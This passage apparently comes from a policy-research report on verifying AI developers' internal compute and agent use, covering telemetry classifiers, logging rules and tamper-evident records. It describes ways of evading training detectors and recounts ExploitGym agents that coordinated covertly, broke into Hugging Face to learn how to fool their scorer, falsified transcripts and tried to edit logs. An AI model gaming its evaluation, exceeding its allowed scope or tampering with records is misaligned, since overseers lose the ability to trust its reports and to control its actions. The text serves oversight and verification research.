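An inspector could not rule out all hidden computation from electricity meter readings alone. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much could be ruled out. The energy needed for one operation varies with the chip, its firmware and its cooling, and the limit on hidden work becomes tighter only if the inspector adds other checks or makes assumptions about that work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, summarise the finding as a bound that holds "only weakly" against an operator trying to hide something.

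### Inferring the type of work from telemetry

An inspector who distrusts the purpose codes could try to infer the type of work from telemetry. Most research on this aims to detect secret training runs, so the methods sort jobs into training, inference and other computation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), the proposal by Heim and colleagues to make computing suppliers act as record-keepers, suggested sorting jobs coarsely with data that suppliers already hold for billing. It cited a 2022 classifier that reached 95 percent accuracy on AI workloads, but cautioned that such results might not carry over to the largest jobs in commercial data centres.

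Three studies from 2026 test what happens when the operator disguises the job. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, in machines with up to eight chips. Once a second, they read nine of the chips' built-in counters, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises for training and then retrained their classifier to recognise them.

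For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary jobs and another 680 of disguised training. The ordinary jobs covered 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Kimpson and colleagues' method uses power readings from the electricity supply of a whole data centre, and they tested it on simulated data.

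| Study | Main result | Result against disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy over all runs | 92.2% on average for disguises new to the classifier; 42.6% for the hardest |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detection for three disguises new to the classifier; 48–88% for a fourth |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% detection, with 1% false alarms | The best disguise hid 73% of five-minute periods, but the meter caught 87% of such runs within a day |

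These methods work because training has a physical pattern that is hard to remove. After a model processes a batch of text, training uses a second pass to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the first. The chips then update the weights. In a large run, thousands of chips typically calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls regularly.

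In both chip-level studies, the hardest disguise to detect was fine-tuning with LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights, while hiding the updates among large amounts of inference. In the recordings by Gargiulo and Kulp, the update took up only about 1 percent of the time. They raised detection to at least 98 percent by adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during an update. But they designed that rule for this particular disguise, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well the method would detect a new one.

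An inspector would have to keep the classifier secret, because an operator who obtains it can evade detection even more effectively. In their last round, Rahman and Tajdari let the disguised job run its own copy of the classifier. The job trained only while the copy put the probability of training below 30 percent, and switched to other work whenever the estimate rose above that. Tactics of this kind escaped the existing classifier up to 94 percent of the time. Retraining restored detection of the tactics the classifier had been trained on, but it caught only 43 to 87 percent of similar new ones.

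Disguising a training run also takes extra time or computation. The four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the best disguise was to vary the amount of work between updates. In a trial with a small real model, training this way needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. Such overhead might deter a company from hiding a training run that takes months. It matters much less for internal misuse, where someone might want only a short fine-tuning job that removes a model's safeguards.

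False alarms would be a practical problem too. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the samples that contained no training. At that rate, 10,000 such samples would produce about 300 false alarms. An inspector could raise the threshold to reduce them, but would then miss more actual training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk evaluations can have a rhythm like that of training, and an AI developer is likely to run many of them.

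The tests also leave out some ordinary conditions. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only inference that processed prompts without generating text. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tried their method on a real data centre, and they acknowledge that a large enough energy store between the chips and the meter could hide the rhythm. Rahman and Tajdari's high accuracy depends on nobody tampering with the counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores signals for use without trusted hardware, but does not claim that they provide cryptographic guarantees.

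Network traffic can also indicate whether chips are training a model or answering queries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips training on different batches of data have to share their results, while chips answering separate queries do not. Newer methods of distributed training may make this approach ineffective, it adds. A monitor at the edge of the data centre would miss most of this traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes such a monitor, which records hashes of everything entering or leaving. It is meant to make it harder to smuggle out the results of a secret job and does not directly prevent the job, whose results may never need to leave if they are used internally.

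Even a perfect classifier would do little to enforce the compute cap. It could expose a training run that the developer had coded as customer service, but the agents in the second row perform inference whether they are building a product or redesigning the training code. Timing and session length may suggest which kind of work they are doing, but not reliably enough to establish whether the company had exceeded 20 percent.

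### Why reinforcement learning blurs the categories

Reinforcement learning makes even training and inference hard to tell apart. A model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The attempts, called rollouts, are inference. Generating them takes up most of the running time, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026) notes that rollouts often run on the same software that companies use to serve customers.

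A chip-level classifier's result depends on how the developer arranges the hardware. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model with a small group of machines to update the weights and a larger group to generate rollouts. A classifier on a machine in the larger group would probably report inference, which would be correct for that machine but misleading about the training job as a whole. *RollVerify* (2026) describes a set-up in which the same chips alternate between rollouts and training, so the result would change from one phase to the next.

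Whether a company complies can depend on how it categorizes its computing. Suppose that one of Heron's agents started a reinforcement-learning experiment in June that used 50,000 chip-hours, with 40,000 for rollouts and 10,000 for weight updates. These are in addition to the 260,000 chip-hours already coded as AI research. If the developer adds only the updates and counts the rollouts as ordinary inference, the research share is just under 19 percent. If it adds the whole experiment, the share is about 21.5 percent, which exceeds the cap.

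None of the three studies reports how accurately its method recognises reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari's 867 training runs consist of supervised training, training spread over several chips, LoRA fine-tuning and disguised jobs. Gargiulo and Kulp tested several forms of fine-tuning, and Kimpson and colleagues excluded training without a regular, synchronised rhythm. The closest match to reinforcement learning may be one of Rahman and Tajdari's disguises, which mixed training with up to 20 times as much inference. It was one of only five families of disguise, out of 20, that their classifier detected less than 90 percent of the time when they were absent from its training data. An honest reinforcement-learning run might therefore look much like an attempt to hide training.

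Reinforcement learning may leave other traces. Gholipour points out that the software holds a whole batch of tasks at the start of each round and often repeats tasks later, whereas customers' requests arrive unpredictably. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes training machines that send new weights to the rollout machines after updates. An inspector with network records from inside the data centre might recognise those transfers, but this remains to be tested.

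### Rules written to fit metadata

Someone who favours metadata could reply that the rules are at fault. A regulator can avoid questions about purpose and quality by limiting things that a machine can measure. Rahman and Tajdari make a narrow version of this argument when they say that an inspector can find out whether a chip is training a model without any access to the content. The rules on approval dates and access already fit. The other three could become:

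- Jobs that an agent's account runs or starts use at most 20 percent of internal chip-hours, whatever their purpose.
- Models without cyber safeguards run only on machines that cannot connect to anything outside the test range.
- No change to the training pipeline goes live until a listed person other than its author has approved it with a physical security key.

These versions are much less ambiguous. An agent started the reinforcement-learning experiment, so all of it would count towards the cap, and nobody would need to decide whether a rollout is research. The key would make it much harder for an agent to approve its own work.

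Permissions offer a practical way to write such rules. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies keep lists of the actions their AI systems may take and the human approval each action requires. An inspector could compare such a list with each account's permissions without reading any prompts. Charnock and colleagues' examples of prohibited uses include access to GPU clusters, unsupervised access to customer data and deploying code to production without supervision. A company can enforce many such prohibitions by withholding a permission, since an agent without access to customer data, for example, cannot misuse that data whatever its instructions.

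The new rules would still measure agents' research poorly. If an engineer started a job that an agent had designed, the agent's share of computing would not change. The cap would also count work unrelated to research, such as an agent reorganising the payroll system. And it would allow more research each year as models became more efficient. If the same work needed half as much computation next year, the company could do twice as much of it with the same number of chip-hours.

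The cyber rule would prevent an unrestricted model from attacking outside systems directly, but it would not prevent an employee from copying the attack program and running it elsewhere. It also would not apply to a model whose safeguards had failed. The approval rule would identify someone accountable for each change, which is valuable even though that person could approve code without reading it. A minimum waiting time would be easy to enforce, but people could satisfy it just by waiting.

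Thresholds on training computation already have this weakness. In an example from Ansari, a model needs 10^26 training operations to reach a capability if it answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make repeated attempts. The model trained with less computation would fall below the EU's threshold despite having the same capability.

These rules therefore suit dangers that grow with the amount of computing or the number of people with access, but they work poorly against sabotage because a harmful change can be small. Actions that are each permitted can also be dangerous in combination. Kwon and Casper argue that when an AI system can call other systems, modify the code they depend on and launch training runs, no single checkpoint captures the combined risk.

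Suppose that two weeks after Heron's approval, a listed researcher asks it to weaken the filter that keeps dangerous material out of the training data. The session lasts ten minutes, uses very little computing and makes no outside connections. Half an hour later, a colleague approves the twelve-line change with his security key. The metadata would satisfy all five revised rules, and would look the same if she had asked Heron to repair the filter. A regulator could add a rule against weakening the filter, but an inspector would have to read the change to enforce it.

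## What prompts, outputs and actions add as evidence

An inspector who can read the twelve-line change can work out which documents the filter used to reject and now lets through. That would normally be enough to tell a weakened filter from a repaired one. It might not show whether the researcher weakened it on purpose, because a careless repair can also let dangerous material in. Her prompt would help show her intent, because the same twelve lines could result from "Loosen this so that more chemistry gets through" or from "this keeps rejecting cookery pages, please fix it".

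Text also helps with two of Heron's original rules that metadata left unsettled, the ones on offensive cyber work and human review. Both Heron and the entries below are invented.

| Rule | Text in the record | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber work | The prompt names a machine in the test range, and every command goes to that machine | No breach in this session |
| Cyber work | The agent writes that a server belongs to another company, then logs in with a password it found | Breach |
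| Cyber work | "Check whether the staging server has the same flaw" | Unclear from the prompt alone |
| Cyber work | The agent writes a working attack program outside the range but never runs it | Depends on whether the rule covers writing |
| Human review | The reviewer asks why line 212 skips a check, and the author corrects it | Someone read that part of the change |
| Human review | The reviewer asks Heron whether the change is safe and approves it on the strength of the answer | Breach if a person must read the code |
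| Human review | "Looks good" | Unclear |

The agent's actions can clarify an ambiguous prompt. If the agent only asked the staging server for its version number, few people would call that an attack. If it broke in, the polite wording of the request makes no difference. No similar evidence will clarify the reviewer's "looks good", because someone who reads code carefully and finds no fault may write nothing else. The reviewer's question to Heron would also be in a different log from his approval, so an inspector who received only the code repository would not see the question.

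### The Hugging Face transcripts

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a much larger test of what text can prove. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string (the flag). The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages.

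Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They drew on a copy of the message board and the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI provided. Metadata could have revealed some of their findings, but not the ones about purpose.

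| Finding | What metadata could have shown | What required the text |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 1.2 million entries in the package store | That they made up some 63,000 messages and 6,000 files |
| Timing | Heavy use from the evening of 8 July, with a peak on 11 July | That most of the traffic at the peak concerned Hugging Face |
| Destinations | Connections to Hugging Face's servers | What the agents were looking for there |
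| Purpose | Very little | Their interest in how the test was scored |
| Knowledge of the boundary | Very little | Remarks that Hugging Face lay outside the task |
| Coordination | Which sessions were active together | Assignments, objections and offers of help |

The middle column assumes good metadata, which OpenAI may not have had. The agents reached the internet through the package store and then often worked from a machine that someone else had rented from a cloud company, so a connection log for a single agent might have shown only visits to the package store, which the agent was allowed to use. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research jobs also shared one login to the store, which would have made it hard to tell which agent had done what.

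The agents wrote their messages in folder names. A company that logged file paths as metadata would have captured most of the conversation without meaning to record any content. Without the paths, it would have had only a count of new folders. Paths can therefore be worth keeping, even though they count as content.

The alerts in this incident came from metadata. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool detected port scanning in the research environment on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents made the store unavailable, and responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI shut down that copy of the store, fixed the weakness and resumed cyber tests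 on 7 July. On 19 July, unusual calls to systems that manage accounts and permissions triggered the alert that led OpenAI to the break-in.

The June responders knew about the message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of it or its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Missing text therefore doesn't explain the delay very well, and more content logging would have helped only if someone with the authority to stop the tests had read the logs.

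### Motive and knowledge of the boundary

Hugging Face's own investigators had a detailed record of what the agents did. According to an extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators recovered logs from a sandbox the agents had used and matched the commands to Hugging Face's platform records. The agents had encrypted some of their material, and the investigators deciphered most of it with the help of language models.

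Fortune (2026) reported on this reconstruction on 29 July, four weeks before Wijk and colleagues published. It described the models as looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and suggested that they may not have seen this as cheating. Both were reasonable inferences from the actions, but the transcripts complicated the first and contradicted the second.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal it. But they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's set-up included no such check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compares them to students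 who steal an answer key and then hunt for the surveillance footage that could expose them.

The evidence for this motive is fairly strong, though it relies on a language model's tags. The model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and tagged each with one or more reasons. It tagged 97 with an interest in the scorer and 89 with an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the tags carefully, and they believe the two motives were often hard to separate. So the July account of agents hunting for answers was more incomplete than wrong. The agents' actions could not show which motive they had, because an agent with either one might have downloaded the same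 files.

The text is clearer about cheating, because the agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such remarks were evidently common, but the search covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, so nobody knows how many of the 700 agents made them. Clearer instructions might help an agent that has misunderstood its limits, but they are unlikely to help one that describes them correctly and exceeds them anyway.

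The transcripts also recorded restraint, which leaves hardly any trace in metadata. One agent called the uploads to Hugging Face malicious and did not take part. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, posted the idea on the message board, and dropped it after a second agent objected that this would be social engineering. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

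It could matter legally whom the agents were trying to deceive. They often wrote about getting past automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. Lawyers could argue about whether fooling an automated scorer counts as deceiving the developer under California's incident rules, but only if they had the agents' text.

### Coordination

Hundreds of the agents turned to Hugging Face within a few hours, so timing could have suggested that they were working together, but it would not have shown who was directing whom. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, sometimes through intermediaries. The agents also developed conventions for reserving shared resources and vetoing each other's plans, though these did not always work. In one case, an agent announced a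 risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results, because the outcome might be useful to the other agents. In the metadata, a session that ended this way would look like an ordinary crash. An inspector who read only session lengths and error codes could easily have concluded that the test software was unreliable.

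Even with the transcripts, the investigators lacked some basic facts that metadata normally supplies. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in the output of a command. When they tested the method on times they already knew, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. They also could not establish why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. They think some outside process probably killed the agents, an event that a job scheduler would normally record.

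### Events outside the session

Suppose that Heron writes an attack program for account u204 inside the test range, as the rule allows. The transcript will be the same whether the engineer later deletes the program or uses it against a real company. His prompt may include a purpose, such as a training exercise for new staff, but that purpose may be false. Records of file transfers would help a little, but not if he had learned the method from Heron's answer.

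Automated work can also continue after a transcript ends. Some of the ExploitGym agents left scripts running to send information about the scorer to the message board once the agents had submitted their work and stopped. Such an agent's transcript can contain the script and the command that started it, but not what the script did after the agent stopped. An inspector would have to look for the results in the records of the system the script contacted.

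Work outside the logged tools leaves no transcript. During the incident, agents passed some files to each other through outside services. An employee could more easily bypass the gateway or ask another company's chatbot on her own phone. Transcripts that show no breach are therefore good evidence about the sessions they cover but weak evidence about the company as a whole. The record of those sessions may also be false in places, since agents had falsified tool calls in about 7 percent of the Hugging Face transcripts.

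### Written reasoning

Most of what the investigators learned about motive came from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect the computation that produced their actions. Dubois and colleagues cite a demonstration of this problem, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Turpin and colleagues gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions, but gave other reasons for the choice and did not mention the pattern.

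The reasoning in the Hugging Face transcripts deserves some trust. The agents went to great lengths to alter the record of their actions, but a search found no sign that they had planned to alter their reasoning to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' written reasoning. If so, the agents had little practice in making it look good. This evidence makes deliberate misdirection less likely but does not rule out the kind of omission Turpin and colleagues found, in which a model leaves out something that influenced it.

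An inspector should therefore give more weight to an agent's damaging statements than to its reassuring ones. If an agent writes that a server is off limits and then breaks into it, it had the information about the limit, whatever else affected its decision. It may also have had that information if it gives an innocent reason for the break-in, or no reason. OpenAI's plans after the incident include more monitoring of written reasoning, which on this view is better suited to catching violations than to confirming that there were none.

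The reasoning can also be hard to follow. The agents wrote in a compressed shorthand, and the published report marks passages whose meaning the investigators could not determine. The word PHASEONE appeared in many messages, and the investigators first thought it was a stage of a joint project. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to the agent that had handed out much of the work.

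### Disagreement between reviewers

Two people can read the same transcript and classify it differently. Dubois and colleagues advise using several human raters for subjective qualities such as harmfulness because the raters will often disagree, but they do not measure how often. The closest measurement in their guide compares a language-model scanner with a human at labelling refusals in cybersecurity tests. The two chose the same label, out of four, for 99 percent of 400 samples. But one researcher supplied all the human labels, on the grounds that refusals are relatively clear-cut, so the result is weak evidence of whether two people would agree that an agent had been deceptive.

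Whether an agent counted as refusing also depended on the definition. After reviewing the results, Dubois and colleagues widened one category to include agents that give up and claim the task is unsolvable. In ExploitGym, where roughly a third of the tasks were impossible, an agent that stopped and reported this would have been labeled as avoiding the task, even though it would arguably have been the best-behaved agent in the test.

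The Hugging Face investigators had similar difficulties. Using a narrow definition, they found that at least 20 percent of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50 percent, but these used looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer. The investigators also merged attempts to alter the logs with attempts to trick the scorer directly in their charts, because their classifier was poor at telling the two apart.

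Two AI agents and the human investigators interpreted one case differently. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and had labelled the change as routine diagnostics. The AI agent that first summarised the episode for the investigators did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI agent reviewed the summary and thought it might have overstated the concern, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators called the conduct straightforwardly malicious and deceptive. They had noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used for the analysis, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the team does not believe the model deceived them, but cannot confirm this.

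A developer could reasonably publish agreement rates for its own reviewers, but a raw percentage can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 sessions and each flags two different sessions from the other. Their agreement rate is 96%, although they agree on no violations. Krippendorff's alpha, one of the measures Dubois and colleagues recommend, corrects for agreement expected by chance and would be about zero here.

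A low score may mean that the reviewers are careless or that the rule is vague. The company with Heron could find out by having two people label the same sample of sessions before the rules take effect. They would probably disagree about the attack program that the agent wrote but never ran, and the company could then decide whether its cyber rule covers writing such a program.

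## Whether the records are complete and unaltered

Two reviewers can agree about every session in Heron's log and still be wrong about what happened, because the log may be false or have gaps. A system can write a false record or none at all, and someone can change a record later. All three failures can affect metadata as well as text. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points to an international standard for auditing company accounts that similarly distinguishes whether the recorded events happened from whether the books contain every event.

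| Failure | In metadata | In a content log |
|---|---|---|
| False when written | A session that rewrote training code has the purpose code "product" | The transcript contains a command that never ran |
| Changed later | Someone moves Heron's first request from 9 June to 10 June | Someone rewords the prompt about the filter |
| Missing | A researcher runs Heron directly from its weights, without the gateway | The scaffold discards a reply it cannot process |

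Cryptography is good at exposing later changes. It does very little about records that were false to begin with or never existed.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The kind of hash that identifies a version of Heron's weights can identify a text just as well. It is typically 32 bytes long whatever the length of the text, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from it or find two texts with the same hash.

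To build a hash chain, the gateway hashes the first record. It then joins that hash to the second record and hashes the two together, joins the result to the third record, and so on. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents with signed permissions, uses a rule of this form:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone changes the date in record 5,000, its hash changes, which changes the hash of record 5,001 and of every later record. An inspector who noted the latest hash the evening before will find that it no longer matches.

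If nobody outside the company has noted a hash, the developer can change the date and recompute the whole chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a log run inside the operator's own systems may reveal tampering but still requires trust in the operator. The early designs had other aims. Haber and Stornetta linked hashes in 1991 to prove when a document existed. *NovaFabric* (2026) reports that Schneier and Kelsey later protected logs so that an intruder who took over the machine could not secretly alter earlier entries. This helps a developer that fears a rogue employee or agent, but a regulator would still have to trust the developer.

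Chains are also slow to check, because connecting one record to the latest hash requires an inspector to work through everything that came after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by arranging the hashes in pairs. With eight records, the developer hashes each record, joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. Repeating the step leaves two and then one, the root. To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the developer supplies the record and three hashes: those of record 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. The inspector combines them in order and checks that the result matches the root.

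Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 100 million records needs about 27 hashes, or 864 bytes at 32 bytes each, because a tree with 27 levels of pairing holds about 134 million records. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach that needs about 3 kilobytes of proof for 80 million events, which is still easy to store or send. The same kind of tree supports Certificate Transparency, the public logs of the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. Those logs also provide consistency proofs, which show that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged, with new ones added at the end.

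### Publishing a daily fingerprint

A developer could build such a tree every night over the day's prompts, outputs and tool calls, and publish only the root, a 32-byte hash from which nobody could read the log. Six months later, an inspector might ask for the session of 24 June in which a researcher had Heron weaken the data filter. The developer would give her that session and the 27 or so hashes needed to recompute the root, without showing her any other session. If her result matched the root published that night, nobody had changed the session's text since then.

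Some entries are short enough to guess, so anyone who received the hash of a neighbouring entry as part of a proof could hash "yes" or "Looks good" and see whether it matched. To prevent this, the developer must add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and reveal the number only with the record. The developer must also publish the root or give it to an independent body, because it could otherwise show different roots to different inspectors.

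*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies the same idea to models. Developers would commit every checkpoint, or saved version of a model, to at least one independent body without revealing it. This would give an inspector a fixed reference when an internal-use log names "Heron" but the developer has retrained that model several times.

The developer can still alter the day's records before it publishes the root, so hourly roots would be better than daily ones. But publishing more often would not make the log more accurate or complete, because a false transcript or a log missing half its sessions still has a valid hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it protects only the events that reach the recorder. *Mandato* claims that an auditor with the log and its checkpoints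 can verify completeness without trusting the operator. That claim holds for entries deleted after a checkpoint, but it cannot hold for actions that never reached the log.

Zhao proves the limitation with an argument that also applies to Heron. In one version of June, Heron receives three requests, all permitted, and the company logs them. In a second version, Heron also receives a forbidden request, which the company leaves out of the log. The log, its signatures and its published root are identical in both versions. An inspector who reads only those records must reach the same verdict in both, so she can never safely conclude that every request was permitted. Zhao assumes that the forbidden request leaves no trace in anyone else's records. To rule out such an omission, the inspector needs a record that the company does not write.

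Proving a breach is easier than proving compliance. In Zhao's invented example, a firm requires a person to approve every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. If the approval log is complete, a single such email without approval disproves the firm's claim that it followed the rule. It is unclear whether two other emails broke the rule. The firm lost the approval log for the hour when the first was sent, during a storage move. The second appears in the mail gateway's records but not in the agent's signed log, which passes every cryptographic check. The agent may have sent it outside the logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

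Zhao would report the lost log as a record-keeping failure and not as a breach of the approval rule. That is fair to an honest firm, but a dishonest one could hide a breach by losing the hour of logs that would show it. A regulator that adopted Zhao's approach would need to penalize the loss itself.

### Anthropic's signatures and weight checks

Anthropic reported on 19 October 2026 that it had begun signing all its internal token traffic. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given text, and checking the signature fails if the text has since changed. The company says that signing has caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". This is some evidence that the checks catch accidental changes, but it does not show how they would perform against someone who had obtained the key.

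Signing was a by-product of a more ambitious project, in which Anthropic built a prototype that runs on production inference and checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. The original goal was to detect sophisticated attackers who modify a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own purposes. Anthropic first called this "provable inference" but now prefers "inference verification" because it believes several methods could give high assurance.

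Anthropic designed both measures to protect itself. Their value to an outsider would depend on what the company let that outsider check.

| Measure | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed token traffic, if the outsider can verify the signatures | Nobody without the key has changed the text since it was signed | Whether Anthropic replaced a text and signed it again; whether it handed over all the traffic; whether the text is true |
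| Weight check, if the outsider has a trusted fingerprint of the weights and can repeat the check | Those weights produced this output | Whether the model also ran without a log; whether the tool results in its prompt were real; what anyone did with the output |

A daily fingerprint would largely prevent Anthropic from replacing and re-signing old texts. Ansari found that two of the three AI providers examined most closely already sign tool calls or agent traces in some form. These let the provider confirm that a trace is intact, but providers have not yet deployed signatures that third parties can verify.

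The weight check could expose a false entry that a signature check would miss. For example, if an employee used a Heron variant that lacks safeguards and the gateway recorded it as the approved model, the entry's signature would be valid, but the output would not match what the approved weights produce.

Anthropic has not described its method. *DiFR* (2025) describes one way to do such a check. A language model chooses each token partly at random, and a number called the seed determines the random choices. An inspector can run the same prompt with the same seed on a trusted copy of the model and compare the tokens. Because of small rounding differences between runs, even the same model may not reproduce its output exactly. In one set of tests in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 repeated runs matched token for token. DiFR therefore measures how far the two outputs diverge. It detected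 a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A lightly fine-tuned variant might be harder to detect, since it would choose many of the same tokens.

The inspector needs a trusted copy of the weights for this, and few developers would give her one. A cryptographic proof would let her check the output without seeing the weights, but producing one is still slow. In *Seal, Then Sample*, one inference with Llama-2-70B, an open model of moderate size, took about 13.9 hours to compute and prove, and 46 seconds to verify. The proof covered only five of 163 parts of the computation. Ansari places such proofs among methods that are roughly five to ten years from deployment, and verification by secure hardware among those that are two to three years away.

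### Records that agents falsified

Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their own transcripts, so that parts of them did not match what the machine had done. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent. Every case they found was a small test and easy to recognise.

The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways. They also cannot rule out subtler falsification, but they reasonably think it unlikely, because if agents had progressed from crude tests to perfect concealment, some attempts in between should have turned up. Other agents tried to edit or delete log entries afterwards. The investigators saw none succeed but cannot rule out that some did.

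Signing would not have helped with the 96 transcripts, because the entries were already false when the log received them. A signature on token traffic could show that a model wrote a given command. An inspector needs a record from the machine to find out whether it ran the command.

The transcripts also had gaps. Wijk and colleagues measured them by picking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The agents in their collection produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity, but the transcripts contained only a little over 90 percent of it, because most transcripts were missing small portions. With a sample of 100, the 90 percent figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Much of the loss seems to have been accidental, since interruptions to the agents' machines erased some recent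 activity.

The investigators could estimate the gaps only because they had the board as a second record. But by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator access to the system behind it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that deletions materially changed the copy, but they had no third record to compare it with.

### A second record outside the scaffold

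In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a second record helps by making a scaffold write false records during 28 runs. In half the runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never written. The scaffold's own hash chain verified all 28 records, but a ledger kept outside the scaffold exposed them all as false.

The ledger contained every message between the scaffold and the model, and every process that started on the machine. The researchers compared it with the scaffold's record. Anything only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, and anything only in the record had been fabricated or rewritten. In a stricter test, they fixed all the rules before making 84 new runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

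Careful reading was much less effective. In an earlier set of 115 records, panels of three people recognised 37 percent of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the originals. The best language model recognised about half of the altered copies, excluding one model that also flagged 42 percent of the originals.

The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the scaffold rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs in the stricter test. A developer using this scaffold could honestly claim to keep every transcript even though most of them had gaps.

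In another experiment, which resembles what happened in the Hugging Face transcripts, Dai and colleagues used a program to change failed test results to passes before either the model or the scaffold saw them. The messages in the ledger then contained the same false results as the record. But the ledger had also stored the exit code, a number the test program returns when it finishes, and this exposed the false results in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

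These runs lasted at most seven minutes each, so the method remains untested on sessions of several hours. A greater difficulty for internal use is that the operator who controls the ledger could rewrite it, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. They checked their ledger against the model supplier's copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched exactly. An AI developer using its own model has no such supplier. Giving the ledger to a separate internal team would guard against a dishonest employee or agent, but a regulator that distrusts the whole company needs figures from outside it.

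### Reconciling the log with the hardware

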